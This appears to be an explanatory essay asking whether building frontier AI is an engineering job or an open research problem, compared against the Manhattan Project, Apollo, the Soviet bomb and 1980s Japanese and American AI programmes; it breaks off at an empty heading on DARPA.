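# Whether frontier AI is a known engineering target or an open research problem

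## What it means for frontier AI to be a known target or an open problem

Frontier AI is the most capable general-purpose AI at a given time. People have long disagreed about what kind of work it takes to build it. Some regard it as a known target, meaning a goal that developers know they can reach by a route whose main steps they understand, so that only money, organisation and engineering remain. They point to the recipe of training large neural networks on more data with more computing power, then improving them by reinforcement learning. Others accept that this recipe has worked so far but doubt that it will lead to transformative AI, meaning AI that changes the economy and the balance of power about as much as the industrial revolution did. They regard that goal as an open problem because they think at least one necessary idea is missing, and that nobody can say what to fund until someone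 has it.

Governments care whether frontier AI is a known target because a known target suits a state that mobilises well, even if it invents poorly. A ministry can set a budget, a deadline and a chain of command, and can tell after two years whether the work is late. It can also fund an open problem, but it has to spread the money over many guesses, most of them wrong, and the advantage goes to the country whose researchers are best at having unlikely ideas and noticing the good ones.

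China's government made AI a national priority in 2017 and invested tens of billions of dollars in it, according to Gordon (2023) in *ChatGPT's rise has China scrambling to catch up*. The American and Chinese approaches probably differ less than Brookings' *Are the US and China really in an AI "race"?* (2026) suggests when it describes American AI innovation as driven by private investment and Chinese innovation as driven by state planning. Investors with government ties took part in more than 140 Chinese AI deals in 2025, according to Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) in *'Chinese companies are born to make money'*, but the investor Kai-Fu Lee insists in the same article that Chinese AI companies run on venture capital and chase profit much as American ones do.

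### How developers make a frontier model

A neural network is a program built from layers of simple connected units. Each connection has a number, its weight, that sets how strongly one unit affects the next. The rules the network follows come from training, not from a programmer. During training, an algorithm compares the network's output with the desired one, adjusts the weights slightly to shrink the error, and repeats this an enormous number of times. Most leading models use a design called the transformer, whose "attention" mechanism lets the network draw more on the parts of its input most relevant to the word it is processing.

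The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review by more than 100 independent experts, describes the stages of AI development. Developers first need tens or hundreds of thousands of chips, such as graphics processors, that perform many simple calculations at once. This computing power is usually called compute and is measured in chips or in single arithmetic operations (FLOP). Developers then collect text, images and other data from across the internet and filter out duplicates and harmful content.

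In pretraining, which takes weeks or months, a language model learns to predict the next piece of text in this collection. The result is a base model with broad knowledge. Its error on text it has not seen, called the pretraining loss, falls in a regular pattern as developers add parameters, data and compute. The formulas fitted to this pattern, known as scaling laws, are a large part of why people talk about a recipe.

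Post-training makes the base model useful. Developers train it further on chosen examples and then apply reinforcement learning (RL), in which the model tries tasks and training adjusts it towards the attempts that score well. The score may come from human preferences or from an automatic check, such as whether a mathematical answer is right or code works. RL with automatic checks helped produce reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer and therefore need more compute each time someone uses them.

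This last stage has grown in importance. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* attributes recent gains increasingly to post-training and to extra compute at the time of use, whereas earlier gains came mostly from larger training runs. Epoch AI, a research organisation, found that the best score on its index of many capability benchmarks grew almost twice as fast over two recent years as over the two before. The pace changed in April 2024, which roughly coincides with the rise of reasoning models. The timing doesn't prove that reasoning models caused the change, but it does suggest that "the recipe" is still changing. RL on checkable tasks was a much smaller part of it a few years ago, and researchers had to discover that it worked.

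Developing a leading system from scratch now costs hundreds of millions of dollars. A developer can get a good system much more cheaply through distillation, which means training a "student" model on the outputs of a stronger "teacher". Some researchers have produced highly capable models this way with as few as 1,000 examples. But distillation needs a teacher that already exists, so it cannot directly advance the frontier.

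### Kai-Fu Lee's age of implementation

The best-known case for treating AI as a matter of execution predates all of this. Lee, a speech-recognition researcher who became president of Google China and then a venture capitalist, made it in his 2018 book *AI Superpowers*. He argued that the great discovery had already been made: deep learning, the training of many-layered networks on large amounts of data. In *The Four Waves of A.I.*, an essay adapted from the book, Lee (2018) wrote that AI had moved "from the era of discovery to the era of implementation".

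In IEEE Spectrum's interview *Former Head of Google China Foresees an AI Crisis*, Kai-Fu Lee argued that many practitioners already knew the algorithms well. He said that what now mattered was speed, execution, capital and access to data, and that China had the edge in all four. Lee also told a conference that the race was over who could implement better, "not who can invent better", as Barrett (2018) reported in *Ex-Google Exec Kai-Fu Lee Says China Is Winning the Race*.

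Lee supported this with rough arithmetic at an event recorded in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The Artificial Intelligence Race and the New World Order*. He estimated that the United States outnumbered China ten to one among perhaps a thousand "super experts", but that China had more of the hundred thousand ordinary experts and many more of the million lesser ones. Chinese companies also had three to four times as many users and recorded three to four times as much about each, since people in China paid, travelled and ordered food through their phones. This gave them about a tenfold advantage in data, and Lee thought more data would improve a product more than three brilliant scientists would.

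Lee acknowledged that his whole argument assumed no "deep learning 2.0" was coming, which "may very well be wrong". He thought the United States would probably lead such a breakthrough, and that China had the engineers to build AI products, "but not to disrupt AI". He judged the risk tolerable because he counted only one real breakthrough in the field's 62 years.

Lee's thesis that AI is now an engineering job covered the application of narrow systems such as loan scoring and face recognition. He saw "no known engineering paths" to artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that matches skilled humans across nearly all intellectual work, and thought it needed dozens of big breakthroughs. People who cite him for the view that the most advanced AI is now an engineering job tend to leave out his position on AGI.

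The forecasts were bold and not quite consistent. China would overtake the United States as global leader within a decade, in the summary by Chandler (2018), in *How China's Rise as AI Superpower Could Reshape the World*. In business AI it could happen in as few as two years, according to NYU Tandon's *Why China could win the 'AI superpowers' war against the US*. By January 2019 Lee was telling a Stanford audience that China had already taken the lead, as Snyder (2019) reported in *Who is winning the artificial intelligence race?*

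The American company OpenAI released ChatGPT, a chatbot built on a large language model, in late 2022. According to Gordon, its success surprised Chinese technology giants, which rushed to catch up. Lee, who had founded the model developer 01.AI, conceded in May 2024 that no Chinese chatbot had yet been good enough. "When GPT-5 comes, we will be steps behind," he said, according to *China is still waiting for its 'ChatGPT moment'* (Rai, 2024).

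The obvious explanation for the forecast's failure is that the second breakthrough arrived and the United States led it, as Lee had said it would. But Google researchers had published the transformer in 2017, a year before the book came out, so the central algorithm was already available to any practitioner who read the paper. The work that followed could be called implementation, though it was very expensive. On this reading Lee's thesis comes off worse, since American laboratories won the kind of contest he expected China to win.

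Lee's data argument failed for a simpler reason. He was counting clicks, payments and taxi rides, but pretraining uses text from across the internet, which American companies could collect as well as anyone. Roach (2023) added that language models benefit from the free flow of ideas, which created a dilemma for a leadership committed to censorship.

American chip controls complicate the comparison. Nvidia and AMD disclosed in September 2022 that Washington had asked them to stop selling their most advanced processors to China. That was only a few months before ChatGPT's release, too late to explain why Chinese companies were unprepared for it, but the controls may explain much of the lag since then. The lag alone is therefore poor evidence that Chinese researchers cannot invent.

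Some of the evidence supports Lee. In robotics, where cost and manufacturing matter a lot, he could argue by October 2025 that Chinese companies such as Unitree led the world in affordable humanoid machines. VentureBeat reported that he credited cheaper production, better supply chains and fast turnaround. Brookings also puts China ahead in physical AI, and the ten-year forecast runs until 2028. Still, in November 2026 Lee estimated that Chinese open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, were six to 12 months behind the leading American ones. He told the *Fortune* programme that Quiroz-Gutierrez wrote up that doubting China's ability to make a breakthrough was "valid" because the United States was "way ahead on that".

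### Matching the frontier, passing it, and reaching transformative AI

People arguing about whether a country can "win" at AI often conflate three goals: matching today's frontier, passing it, and reaching transformative AI. The evidence on each is quite different.

A developer that wants to match the frontier knows it can be done, because a rival has done it. It often knows roughly how, and it may be able to distil the rival's model. Followers have a good record. In May 2023 the top American model, OpenAI's GPT-4, had a clear lead on Arena, which ranks models by users' votes between pairs of answers, according to Fortune's (2026) report on Stanford University's AI Index. In February 2025 a reasoning model from the Chinese company DeepSeek briefly drew level with the American leader, and by March 2026 the American lead was 2.7 percent, according to passages of the index quoted by Futurism.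 Private investment in AI in 2025 was $258.9 billion in the United States and $12.4 billion in China. These figures leave out public money, so they understate the Chinese effort, but a gap of only a few percent in ratings despite a twentyfold gap in private spending suggests that following is cheap. Samm Sacks of Johns Hopkins University called the American lead "narrow and fragile" in Chan and Castillo (2026), *As the world debates the risks of AI*.

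Passing the frontier is harder to plan than reaching it, because the leader has no finished product to study and no stronger model to distil from. Part of the work may still be routine, if more compute reliably produces a better model, but the rest is experimenting to find what works. Lee himself called this a good reason for American companies to spend more, because they attract the best researchers and give them enough compute to experiment.

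Whether any Chinese model has passed the frontier depends on the measure. The AI Index found that American and Chinese models had traded places at the top of Arena several times since early 2025. But models from OpenAI or Google DeepMind set all nine records on Epoch AI's capability index between the end of March 2025 and early March 2026. A model can please Arena's users as much as the leader does without extending what AI can do on difficult tests, so Epoch's index is better evidence of who finds new methods.

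Nobody has reached transformative AI, so nobody can copy it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* considers it plausible that progress to 2030 slows or stalls, continues at its recent rate, or speeds up dramatically. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, argues that scaling the present recipe further will not be enough. Lee's own views show how unreliable expert judgement has been on this. In 2018 he thought dozens of breakthroughs were needed. In a podcast interview, *Ep. 12 - Machine Learning and Speech Recognition with Kai-Fu Lee* (2026), he said he was surprised by how far scaled-up transformers and RL had come, and predicted Nobel-level work by AI within three to four years. He advised doctoral students either to team up with a company that has compute or to invent the next transformer, advice that both sides of the dispute could accept.

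The same system can therefore be a known target for one country and an open problem for another. The makers of the first reasoning model had to bet that the method would work, but once the model was on sale, building a similar one was an engineering project for everyone else. A government content to stay six months behind the frontier can draw up a plan, whereas one that insists on reaching transformative AI first may be paying for something that nobody can yet specify.

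### Four questions to ask of each case

Past projects differ in which parts of the job were settled at the start, and four questions bring this out.

1. Did people know that success was possible? A rival's working product settles this, and sound theory or an example in nature can come close. Lee compared AGI with human flight, for which a scientist of a thousand years ago would have seen no engineering means. Birds had shown all along that flight was possible, which was little help in building an aeroplane.

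2. Did they know a route? The test is whether somebody could have written down the main steps at the outset, and whether the plan then survived contact with the work. A project may have several candidate routes and enough money to try them all, which is an intermediate case and a common one.

3. Could they measure progress on the way? Good measurement lets a project drop failing approaches early, and it can partly make up for a missing route. AI has plenty of benchmarks. But Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, argues that none of them gives an interval scale, on which each extra point means the same amount of improvement, as each degree Celsius means the same amount of heat. If that's right, rising scores can show that one model beats another without showing how much of the distance to AGI remains.

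4. Did the know-how transfer? Published methods may be enough for a competent outsider, or the work may depend on tacit knowledge, the know-how that people carry and that written instructions do not pass on. In 2018 Lee contrasted AI with nuclear weapons, a technology he described as secret and hugely expensive, whereas college students were starting companies with AI's well-known algorithms. Frontier AI has since moved some way towards the nuclear end of that comparison. It costs hundreds of millions of dollars, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes how little outsiders know about how companies develop their most advanced models. Distillation works against the secrecy, because it can spread a model's abilities even when its developer keeps the weights private.

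## The Manhattan Project and Apollo as models for building AGI

People who want a government to build AGI are usually thinking of the Manhattan Project, which produced the atomic bomb between 1942 and 1945, or the Apollo programme, which landed astronauts on the Moon in 1969. In both cases the US government set a goal, spent heavily and achieved it within a decade. AI today would have to resemble nuclear physics in 1942 or rocketry in 1961 for these successes to support the view that frontier AI is a known engineering target. Whether it does depends on what the engineers knew when funding began, and the bomb's engineers knew less than most people remember.

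### What physicists knew about the bomb

In December 1938 the Berlin chemists Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann found that neutrons could split the nucleus of a uranium atom into two roughly equal pieces. This process, which physicists named fission, released a great deal of energy and several neutrons. Those neutrons might split other nuclei and start a chain reaction, which could run steadily in a reactor or grow into an explosion.

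*The Manhattan Project*, a short official history (Fehner and Gosling, 2012), explains why this was not yet enough to build a bomb. Only the isotope uranium-235 looked usable, and it makes up 0.7 percent of natural uranium. Nearly all the rest is uranium-238, which is barely heavier and chemically identical, so chemistry could not separate the two. Nobody had a physical method proven to work in any quantity.

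In 1940 two refugee physicists in Britain, Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls, estimated the critical mass of pure uranium-235, the smallest amount that can sustain a chain reaction. They put rough values into a formula that Peierls had already published and got about 600 grams, according to the American Nuclear Society's *The Frisch-Peierls memorandum*. The modern figure is about 46 kilograms, more than 75 times their estimate. Even so, *Revisiting the Frisch–Peierls Memorandum* (2024) judges their analysis "fundamentally sound". The theory was right but the measurements they used were poor, so anyone with better measurements could correct the answer.

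The US government was slow to fund the work. It first spent money on it in February 1940, providing $6,000, according to the US Department of Energy's *Manhattan Project* (2010), an official history. In 1939 Enrico Fermi, the physicist who led the work on chain reactions, had seen "little likelihood of an atomic bomb". As late as May 1941, a National Academy of Sciences committee thought a bomb could not be ready before 1945 and could not predict when one would be.

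That summer, a report by the British government's MAUD Committee changed American minds. It estimated that ten kilograms of uranium-235 would make a bomb that existing aircraft could carry, and that the bomb could be ready in about two years. An American review in November confirmed the basic conclusion but put the critical mass anywhere between two and 100 kilograms. When Franklin Roosevelt approved the project in January 1942, its most important quantity was still uncertain by a factor of 50. But physicists could put limits on that quantity, and planners could use those limits to estimate how large a factory they needed.

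### Paying for several routes at once

The planners did not know how to make the fuel. By the spring of 1942 they had four candidate methods:

- **Electromagnetic separation.** A magnetic field bends a stream of the lighter uranium atoms more sharply than the heavier ones. One of the devices that existed in 1940 would have needed 27,000 years to collect a single gram.
- **Gaseous diffusion.** Molecules of a gas containing the lighter isotope pass slightly more easily through a porous barrier, so a long series of barriers gradually enriches the gas. Nobody could yet make a good enough barrier.
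- **The centrifuge.** A fast-spinning cylinder throws the heavier gas outwards.
- **Plutonium.** A reactor turns common uranium-238 into a new element, which also undergoes fission and which chemists can separate because it is chemically different.

On 23 May 1942 the committee in charge recommended pushing all four methods towards production, because its members could not tell which would work best. In November they dropped the centrifuge, whose parts kept failing under vibration. General Leslie Groves, the army engineer who now ran the project, moved the other methods towards full-scale construction, even though the gaseous diffusion team had not yet produced any uranium-235.

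Groves wanted the chemical company DuPont to design and build the plutonium plant. DuPont pointed out that nobody knew whether a chain reaction would happen, and rated the chance of mass-producing plutonium by 1945 as low. On 1 December 1942, Groves told the company to start design and construction. Fermi's team achieved the first self-sustaining chain reaction in Chicago the next day.

This insurance was expensive, but the project needed it. The MAUD Committee had recommended gaseous diffusion alone and dismissed plutonium, electromagnetic separation, the centrifuge and thermal diffusion. The Americans eventually built production plants for all of these except the centrifuge. If they had saved money by following the best plan available in 1941, they would have had no plutonium, the material used in the Nagasaki bomb.

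Physicists expected the bomb itself to be the easy part. According to the sociologist Donald MacKenzie's *Knowing Machines*, the future Nobel laureate Eugene Wigner advised a colleague not to bother joining the new design laboratory at Los Alamos. In May 1942 Robert Oppenheimer, who became the laboratory's director, thought about six theorists could solve the theoretical design problems. The first plan for the laboratory had room for 43 people, including five secretaries. Less than three years later, the laboratory had a technical staff of about 3,000.

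The worst surprise came in the spring of 1944, when the team learned that plutonium from reactors contained an isotope that gave off far more stray neutrons than expected. The team had planned to fire one piece of plutonium into another with a kind of gun, but the neutrons would set off the reaction too early and waste most of the explosion. The laboratory abandoned the plutonium gun that July. The gun still worked for uranium, so the project had one workable bomb design, but the huge plutonium works would be useless unless somebody found another design for plutonium.

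The laboratory turned to implosion, in which explosives squeeze a ball of plutonium from all sides at once. The idea already existed, but making it work required hydrodynamics and high explosives, with which the physicists had much less experience. MacKenzie records more than 20,000 explosive castings for test implosions over 18 months. The team was still unsure of the result, so it tested a whole device in the New Mexico desert in July 1945.

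The Manhattan Project was arguably somewhere between a known target and an open problem. Sound theory showed that a bomb was very probably possible, and several people could have listed candidate routes in 1942, but nobody could have said which would work. One of the main designs failed a year before the end. The Congressional Research Service's *The Manhattan Project, the Apollo Program, and Federal Energy Technology R&D Programs* reports an original estimate of about $148 million for 1942 to 1944 and a final cost of $2.2 billion to 1946, roughly 15 times as much.

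### Apollo and the advantage of a clear goal

More of the necessary science was known when Apollo began. By the time Congress funded it in 1961, rockets had put satellites and a Soviet cosmonaut into orbit, and engineers could use Newton's mechanics to calculate the path to the Moon. They knew much less about the Moon's surface. Some scientists feared that astronauts would sink into it as if into quicksand, according to The Planetary Society's *3 charts that show how Artemis compares to Apollo*, and NASA launched 21 robotic missions in seven years to find out.

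NASA also had to choose how to reach the Moon. It could send one enormous rocket straight to the surface, assemble a ship in Earth orbit, or leave the main ship circling the Moon while a small lander went down and came back to meet it. In 1962 it chose the third plan, although no two spacecraft had yet completed a rendezvous, even in Earth orbit. Engineers could compare the weight and fuel of the three plans largely by calculation, so NASA did not have to build all three, whereas Groves had no reliable way to rank his methods on paper.

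The dollar figures below come from the Congressional Research Service. Fehner and Gosling give the Manhattan Project's workforce, and American Spacecraft's *Gearing Up for Project Apollo* gives NASA's.

| | Manhattan Project | Apollo |
|---|---|---|
| Years counted | 1942–46 | 1960–73 |
| Total cost in 2008 dollars | $22 billion | $98 billion |
| Share of GDP in the peak year | 0.4% | 0.4% |
| Share of federal spending in the peak year | 1.0% | 2.2% |
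| Workforce | 130,000 at the peak | 36,000 at NASA (1966) and 376,700 at contractors (1965) |

Adjusting for inflation understates what Apollo would cost a modern economy. Spending the same share of GDP in 2019 would have taken about $702 billion, according to a calculation reported in CBS News' *Apollo 11*. The Planetary Society's *How much did the Apollo program cost?* argues that Apollo succeeded partly because it had full funding early, when the hard development problems came up, and that few NASA programmes since have had this.

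The Congressional Research Service compared the Manhattan Project and Apollo with federal research on energy technology after the oil shocks of the 1970s. The energy research cost $118 billion in 2008 dollars over 35 years, more than either project, and most observers rate it as less successful. The analysts pointed to two differences. The bomb and the Moon landing were single, concrete goals, while the energy programmes pursued diversity of supply, commercial viability and environmental protection, which sometimes conflicted. The government was also the customer for the bomb and the Moon landing, whereas new energy technologies had to sell on the open market. Lower annual funding could also explain part of the gap, since energy research never took more than about 0.1 percent of GDP in a year. Still, the comparison suggests that a large budget may not make up for a vague goal.

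### The Soviet bomb and tacit knowledge

The Manhattan Project was the work of a rich country that had just taken in many of Europe's best physicists. The Soviet Union was poorer and damaged by war, though Stalin could direct people and materials as he liked. It tested an atomic bomb in August 1949, sooner than American leaders had expected. Houghton (2014), in *(W)Archives*, recounts that when the Second World War ended, American intelligence agencies thought 1953 the most probable date for a Soviet bomb, Groves predicted 20 years, and President Truman expected that the Soviets would never build one.

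According to Mackenzie and Spinardi, in *Isn't it time we forgot about the atomic bomb?*, Klaus Fuchs, a German-born physicist at Los Alamos, gave Soviet intelligence a sketch, measurements and a detailed description of the plutonium bomb in June 1945. The Soviet designers set out to copy it. Although they had top priority from Stalin and some of the best physicists in Europe, they took four years, slightly longer than the Americans had needed for the original.

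That delay is central to the argument of MacKenzie and Spinardi (1995), in *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons*. They hold that bomb-making depends on tacit knowledge, the standard example of which is knowing how to ride a bicycle. Drawings and equations can be mailed from one country to another, but not the skills needed to cast explosives without bubbles or handle molten plutonium.

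In a longer version of the argument, published as a book, MacKenzie tests it against one programme after another. Yuli Khariton, who led the Soviet design team, named 70 people he needed and ended up with many times that number. He later said that Fuchs's information had not reduced the experimental work much, because the Soviet team had to repeat the same calculations and experiments.

Britain is a better test, since more than 20 of its scientists had worked at Los Alamos and wrote a manual from memory. The work still took five years. None of them knew how to make a crucible that could withstand molten plutonium, and the team eventually changed the design. Pakistan reportedly received a proven Chinese design and took several years to master it. Iraq bought furnaces, presses and high-speed cameras from Western companies but had no working weapon by 1991, partly because it lacked skilled people.

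MacKenzie himself raises some of the objections to this view. As far as anyone knows, every foreign programme succeeded with its first test. This counts against the theory that outsiders lack essential skills, especially since Livermore, a second American laboratory with access to the Los Alamos secrets, failed with its first two. Most of these countries also had to build an entire industry to produce uranium or plutonium, so the years they took do not measure the difficulty of bomb design alone. According to Nautilus' *How Three Students Designed an Atomic Bomb*, Livermore later recruited three young physicists who knew nothing about bombs to see whether outsiders could design one from public information, and they produced a design. The experiment did not test whether they could have built the bomb, and most of the tacit knowledge lies in building it.

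Dennis gives the most sensible summary in *Tacit Knowledge as a Factor in the Proliferation of WMD*, an article in a CIA journal. A country without the know-how will have more early failures, spend more and take longer, but it will probably succeed in building the weapon.

The Soviet bomb project is often cited as proof that a dictatorship can acquire a technology invented elsewhere by mobilising resources, and for the most part it is. It also shows how a follower benefits from knowing that something works. Before 1945 the Soviet government doubted that a bomb was feasible enough to justify the expense, and Hiroshima removed that doubt. Soviet designers then knew that both uranium and plutonium worked, so they could concentrate on plutonium first and skip much of the work on backup approaches that Groves had funded. They still had to do most of the practical work themselves. Soviet physics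 was also strong, so the case is weaker evidence about a state that has money and engineers but few original scientists.

Theft helps a follower more in AI than it did with the bomb. Someone who stole a bomb design still had to build the bomb, but someone who steals a model's weights has the finished product and, with enough chips, can run it the same day. Tacit knowledge therefore protects a laboratory's ability to build its next model much better than it protects the model it has just built.

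### Proposals for a national AGI project

The best-known argument for a new Manhattan Project came from Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, in 2024. In *IV. The Project*, part of his series *Situational Awareness*, he predicted that the US government would be running some form of AGI project by 2027 or 2028. He compared AI in 2024 to physics in 1939, when a few people such as Leo Szilard foresaw a bomb but officials gave Fermi only $6,000. As results accumulated, most physicists became convinced, and the government followed. He expected the same sequence in AI, perhaps after a frightening demonstration of what a model could do.

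He thought the government should take charge mainly for reasons of security, control and safety, rather than for its skill at research. He argued that no private company could protect its model weights from a determined foreign intelligence service. He did not want a chief executive to command what might be the most powerful weapon in the world. And he thought competing companies would cut corners on safety just as AI began to improve itself very quickly. He expected the leading companies to "voluntarily" merge their efforts under something like a defence contract, rather than be literally nationalised. Congress would provide trillions of dollars, and a core team of a few hundred researchers would move to a secure site.

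Aschenbrenner bases his technical confidence on extrapolating past growth in compute and algorithms, and this essay assumes the result. Someone who thinks an essential idea is missing could accept everything he says about espionage and chains of command and still expect his project to fail. His forecast covers another year or two, but at the end of 2026 the leading American companies were still rivals with separate research programmes.

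In November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire AGI. It asked Congress for long-term contracting authority and money for leading AI, cloud and data-centre companies, and for the highest defence priority rating for their supplies, so that their orders are filled first. It described AGI as systems that match or exceed human ability in all cognitive domains and would outdo the sharpest human minds at every task.

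The Commission's recommendation covers contracts and supplies but does not identify a research problem to solve. That makes sense if scaling up existing methods will produce AGI. The planners who went to Washington in May 1942 had four physical processes and a rough idea of how much material they needed, and the Commission's proposal has no equivalent of either.

Matt Chessen, a former diplomat at the research organisation RAND, and Craig Martell, once the Pentagon's chief AI officer, replied in *Beyond a Manhattan Project for Artificial General Intelligence* (2025) that Apollo was the better model. They argue that a secret military programme would destroy the public trust needed for people to use AI, and would push China into a race that the United States could lose. The current approach to AI depends on data centres and power stations, and they note that China is very good at building both.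 They cite its plans for 150 new reactors between 2020 and 2035 and say it is adding generating capacity five times as fast as the United States. If AGI only takes large construction projects, as the mobilisation argument holds, the United States may have chosen a contest that favours China.

They would therefore spend public money on what private companies neglect, including AI education, energy supply, safety research and technical approaches other than the transformer. Funding alternatives would protect the United States if the current approach stopped yielding progress or if China found a better one.

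Chessen and Martell's plan is a poor match for the Apollo programme. Apollo had one goal, and everyone could see on live television when it was reached. Their plan has seven objectives, ranging from health care and national data systems to diplomacy with China, and most of the customers would be private. By the Congressional Research Service's criteria, it looks much more like the energy programmes of the 1970s. The plan might still be good policy, but the success of the Moon landing is weak evidence for it.

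### Objections to the comparison

In *Five Ways AI Is Not Like the Manhattan Project* (around 2019), the historian Joseph Martin and the philosopher Marta Halina object that the hard science came before the Manhattan Project. They argue that the project could draw on about half a century of atomic and nuclear physics, while nobody understands the principles behind intelligence of any kind.

*Laughable Madness*, which the AI researcher Kristinn Thórisson wrote after the Commission's recommendation, argues that contemporary AI has no theory at all and that a Manhattan Project for AGI would be like a Manhattan Project for alchemy in the 1100s. Alchemists had impressive tools but no idea what matter was made of, so no amount of funding could have helped them.

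One reply is that the physics was less finished than Martin and Halina suggest. They write that the Manhattan Project needed very little new nuclear physics, but a new finding about stray neutrons from plutonium ruled out one of the main bomb designs in 1944.

A better reply is that engineers can do without a full theory if they have reliable regularities, and AI has some, such as the scaling laws that let developers predict a model's loss before they train it. Thórisson's comparison with alchemy also overlooks that human brains show general intelligence to be physically possible, whereas the alchemists had never seen lead become gold. His description of AI as a disappointing tool is out of date. The best systems now complete AI research tasks that take human experts hours or days, according to *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026).

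These replies don't fully answer the objection. Frisch and Peierls had a formula for the quantity of uranium that would explode. AI developers have a formula that predicts a model's prediction error, but nobody has one for how low that error must fall before the model counts as AGI. A minister who asks how much compute is enough will therefore get a guess, without even the broad limits that the physicists offered in 1941. Earlier large government AI programs, Japan's Fifth Generation project and the US Strategic Computing Initiative, also had no way to calculate how far they were from their goals.

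Martin and Halina also argue that people building a bomb can tell when they have finished. Everyone at the Trinity test, the desert explosion of July 1945, could see that the device worked, but researchers cannot agree on what would count as general intelligence in an animal, let alone a machine.

A government could avoid the problem by choosing a narrower target. Chan and colleagues describe automating AI research as a goal that frontier companies already pursue, in a mostly digital field with many clear measures of success. A state could write a contract for that goal, which counters the objection that there is nothing to aim at. It is still unclear whether achieving it would lead to AGI or transformative AI, and therefore whether it is the right target.

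Martin and Halina's remaining points concern people, money and fear. The bomb project brought refugees and Americans together in one place under military discipline, it had nearly unlimited funds, and its scientists believed they were racing Hitler. AI had none of this in 2019, when Martin and Halina could say that no government was spending close to Manhattan levels on any single AI project. Private spending has since made the point about money out of date, and competition with China supplies at least some of the urgency. The point about people still holds, because the best AI researchers work for competing companies, and a government that wanted them in one laboratory would have to buy out or compel their employers.

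Other critics think the comparison fails because AI, unlike a bomb, is a general input to almost every kind of work. Martin and Halina think AI is more like the electrical grid, which grew piecemeal, mostly in private hands, and changed life gradually. Chessen and Martell also reject the idea of a "wonder weapon" and follow the political scientist Jeffrey Ding in arguing that national power comes mainly from spreading a technology through the economy. On this view, a country could build the first AGI and still fall behind a rival that used a slightly worse one throughout its economy.

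Aschenbrenner answers that nuclear technology had civilian uses too. The government built the bomb, and private companies later built power stations, just as Boeing used its experience with military bombers to build the 707 airliner. He thinks superintelligence, meaning AI much smarter than any human, would give its owner such a military advantage that its early years would be a matter of national security, whatever happened later.

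The atomic bomb is a better comparison for AGI than the power grid if capability jumps suddenly, with AI research speeding itself up enough to turn a lead of months into a lead of years. The grid fits better if AI keeps improving in steps and rivals stay a few months apart, because no single moment then decides the contest. Either way, the dispute is about what a country gains by finishing first, not whether AGI can be built to a plan. Being general-purpose doesn't rule that out, since power stations are general-purpose too and engineers routinely build them on schedule.

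### What governments and companies are paying for

The US government has so far invoked the Manhattan Project without funding AI on a comparable scale. President Donald Trump's executive order of November 2025, which launched the Genesis Mission, compares the effort with the Manhattan Project in urgency and ambition. It directs the Department of Energy to connect its supercomputers and scientific data into a platform for training scientific models and running AI agents that help with research. The order aims to apply AI to fields such as energy and materials, not to build AGI. An executive order cannot appropriate money, so the department depends on Congress for funding. The AI task force that Trump announced in October 2026 would also need Congress to give it a research budget.

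Private companies are now spending on the scale that the government did in the 1940s and 1960s. Chan and colleagues report that frontier AI companies are deploying more capital, as a share of American GDP, than the Manhattan Project and Apollo combined. A rough check supports this. Each project's spending peaked at 0.4 percent of GDP, which Chessen and Martell equate with about $100 billion today, though they wrongly treat that share as each project's yearly average. The two peaks together would come to about $200 billion a year, and American private investment in AI was already well above that in 2025.

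Groves had no customers, so all of the Manhattan Project's money went towards the bomb, while AI companies also spend on chips and buildings that serve their users. Because these companies expect to earn the money back, their spending is easier to sustain than a wartime budget, but they could also lose their funding more easily if investors change their minds.

AI investment is also less diversified than its size suggests. The committee of May 1942 divided its money among four methods that relied on different physics, so a failure in one was no reason to abandon the others. Today's companies compete fiercely, but Chessen and Martell note that private investors heavily favour the transformer and generative AI. If that approach has a flaw like the one in the plutonium gun, it will affect most of the laboratories at once.

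## Japan's Fifth Generation project and the US Strategic Computing Initiative

Japan's Fifth Generation Computer Systems project began in 1982 and the US Strategic Computing Initiative in 1983. Each was a ten-year government programme to build intelligent machines. Both had good engineers and a detailed plan, but neither reached its main goals. They are a more direct test of the mobilisation argument than the Manhattan Project or Apollo, because their target was AI itself.

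### Japan's bet on logic

Japan's Ministry of International Trade and Industry (MITI) had funded and coordinated a project that helped Japanese companies dominate the memory chip market, according to *A historical perspective on developing foundations iInfo(TM) information systems* (2009). MITI hoped to repeat this success with whole computers and overtake IBM. It also wanted to show that Japan could invent technology, since critics accused the country of copying the United States. Logic programming suited both purposes because most of the work on it came from outside the United States.

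In logic programming, the programmer supplies facts and rules and the computer works out what follows from them, whereas in most programming languages the programmer writes out the steps for the computer to follow. Given a list of each person's parents and a rule that a parent's parent is a grandparent, the computer can find everybody's grandparents. Prolog, the best-known logic programming language, tries the rules in order and goes back to try another when one fails.

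MITI set up a research institute, ICOT, to run the project. ICOT's *Overview of The Fifth Generation Computer Systems Project* describes logical inference from stored knowledge as the central function of future computers. If that was right, a machine that drew inferences much faster would be a big step towards machine intelligence. ICOT planned to build one by running many processors in parallel. It divided the work into three stages and planned each in detail only when the one before was ending, which made the project more flexible than its reputation suggests. But logic programming stayed at the centre throughout.

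The Fifth Generation project cost ¥54.15 billion (about $417 million) and employed around 100 young engineers, according to *A Retrospective and Prospects of the Fifth Generation Computer Project* (Ishikawa, 1993).

### What ICOT built and why few people used it

By 1992 ICOT had built parallel inference computers with about 1,000 processors in total, an operating system for them and a new programming language, KL1. It reported that programs ran dozens to hundreds of times faster than on a single processor. In his *Evaluation Report on the FGCS Project* (1992), the German computer scientist Wolfgang Bibel praised the gains from parallelism and the use of logic to design hardware and software together.

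ICOT's engineers had to give up part of the original idea to combine logic programming with parallel hardware. *Fifty Years of Prolog and Beyond* (2022) describes how they moved from Prolog to "committed choice", in which the computer follows the first rule that passes a test and drops the alternatives. This makes it easier to divide work among processors, but the programmer loses Prolog's automatic search for other answers, which was much of the language's appeal for AI.

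*Inconsistency Robustness in Logic Programs* (2009), a paper critical of the logic-programming tradition, says that Japanese companies refused to turn ICOT's hardware into products. The Asia Business Daily's *1980s Japan 5th Generation Computer Project* reports that MITI gave the software away, but few people took it. Customers would have had to adopt an unfamiliar language and an unusual machine while ordinary computers improved every year. ICOT's speed figures didn't help them decide whether to switch, because the figures compared many processors with one, not with the computers companies could already buy.

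### DARPA's plan for machine intelligence

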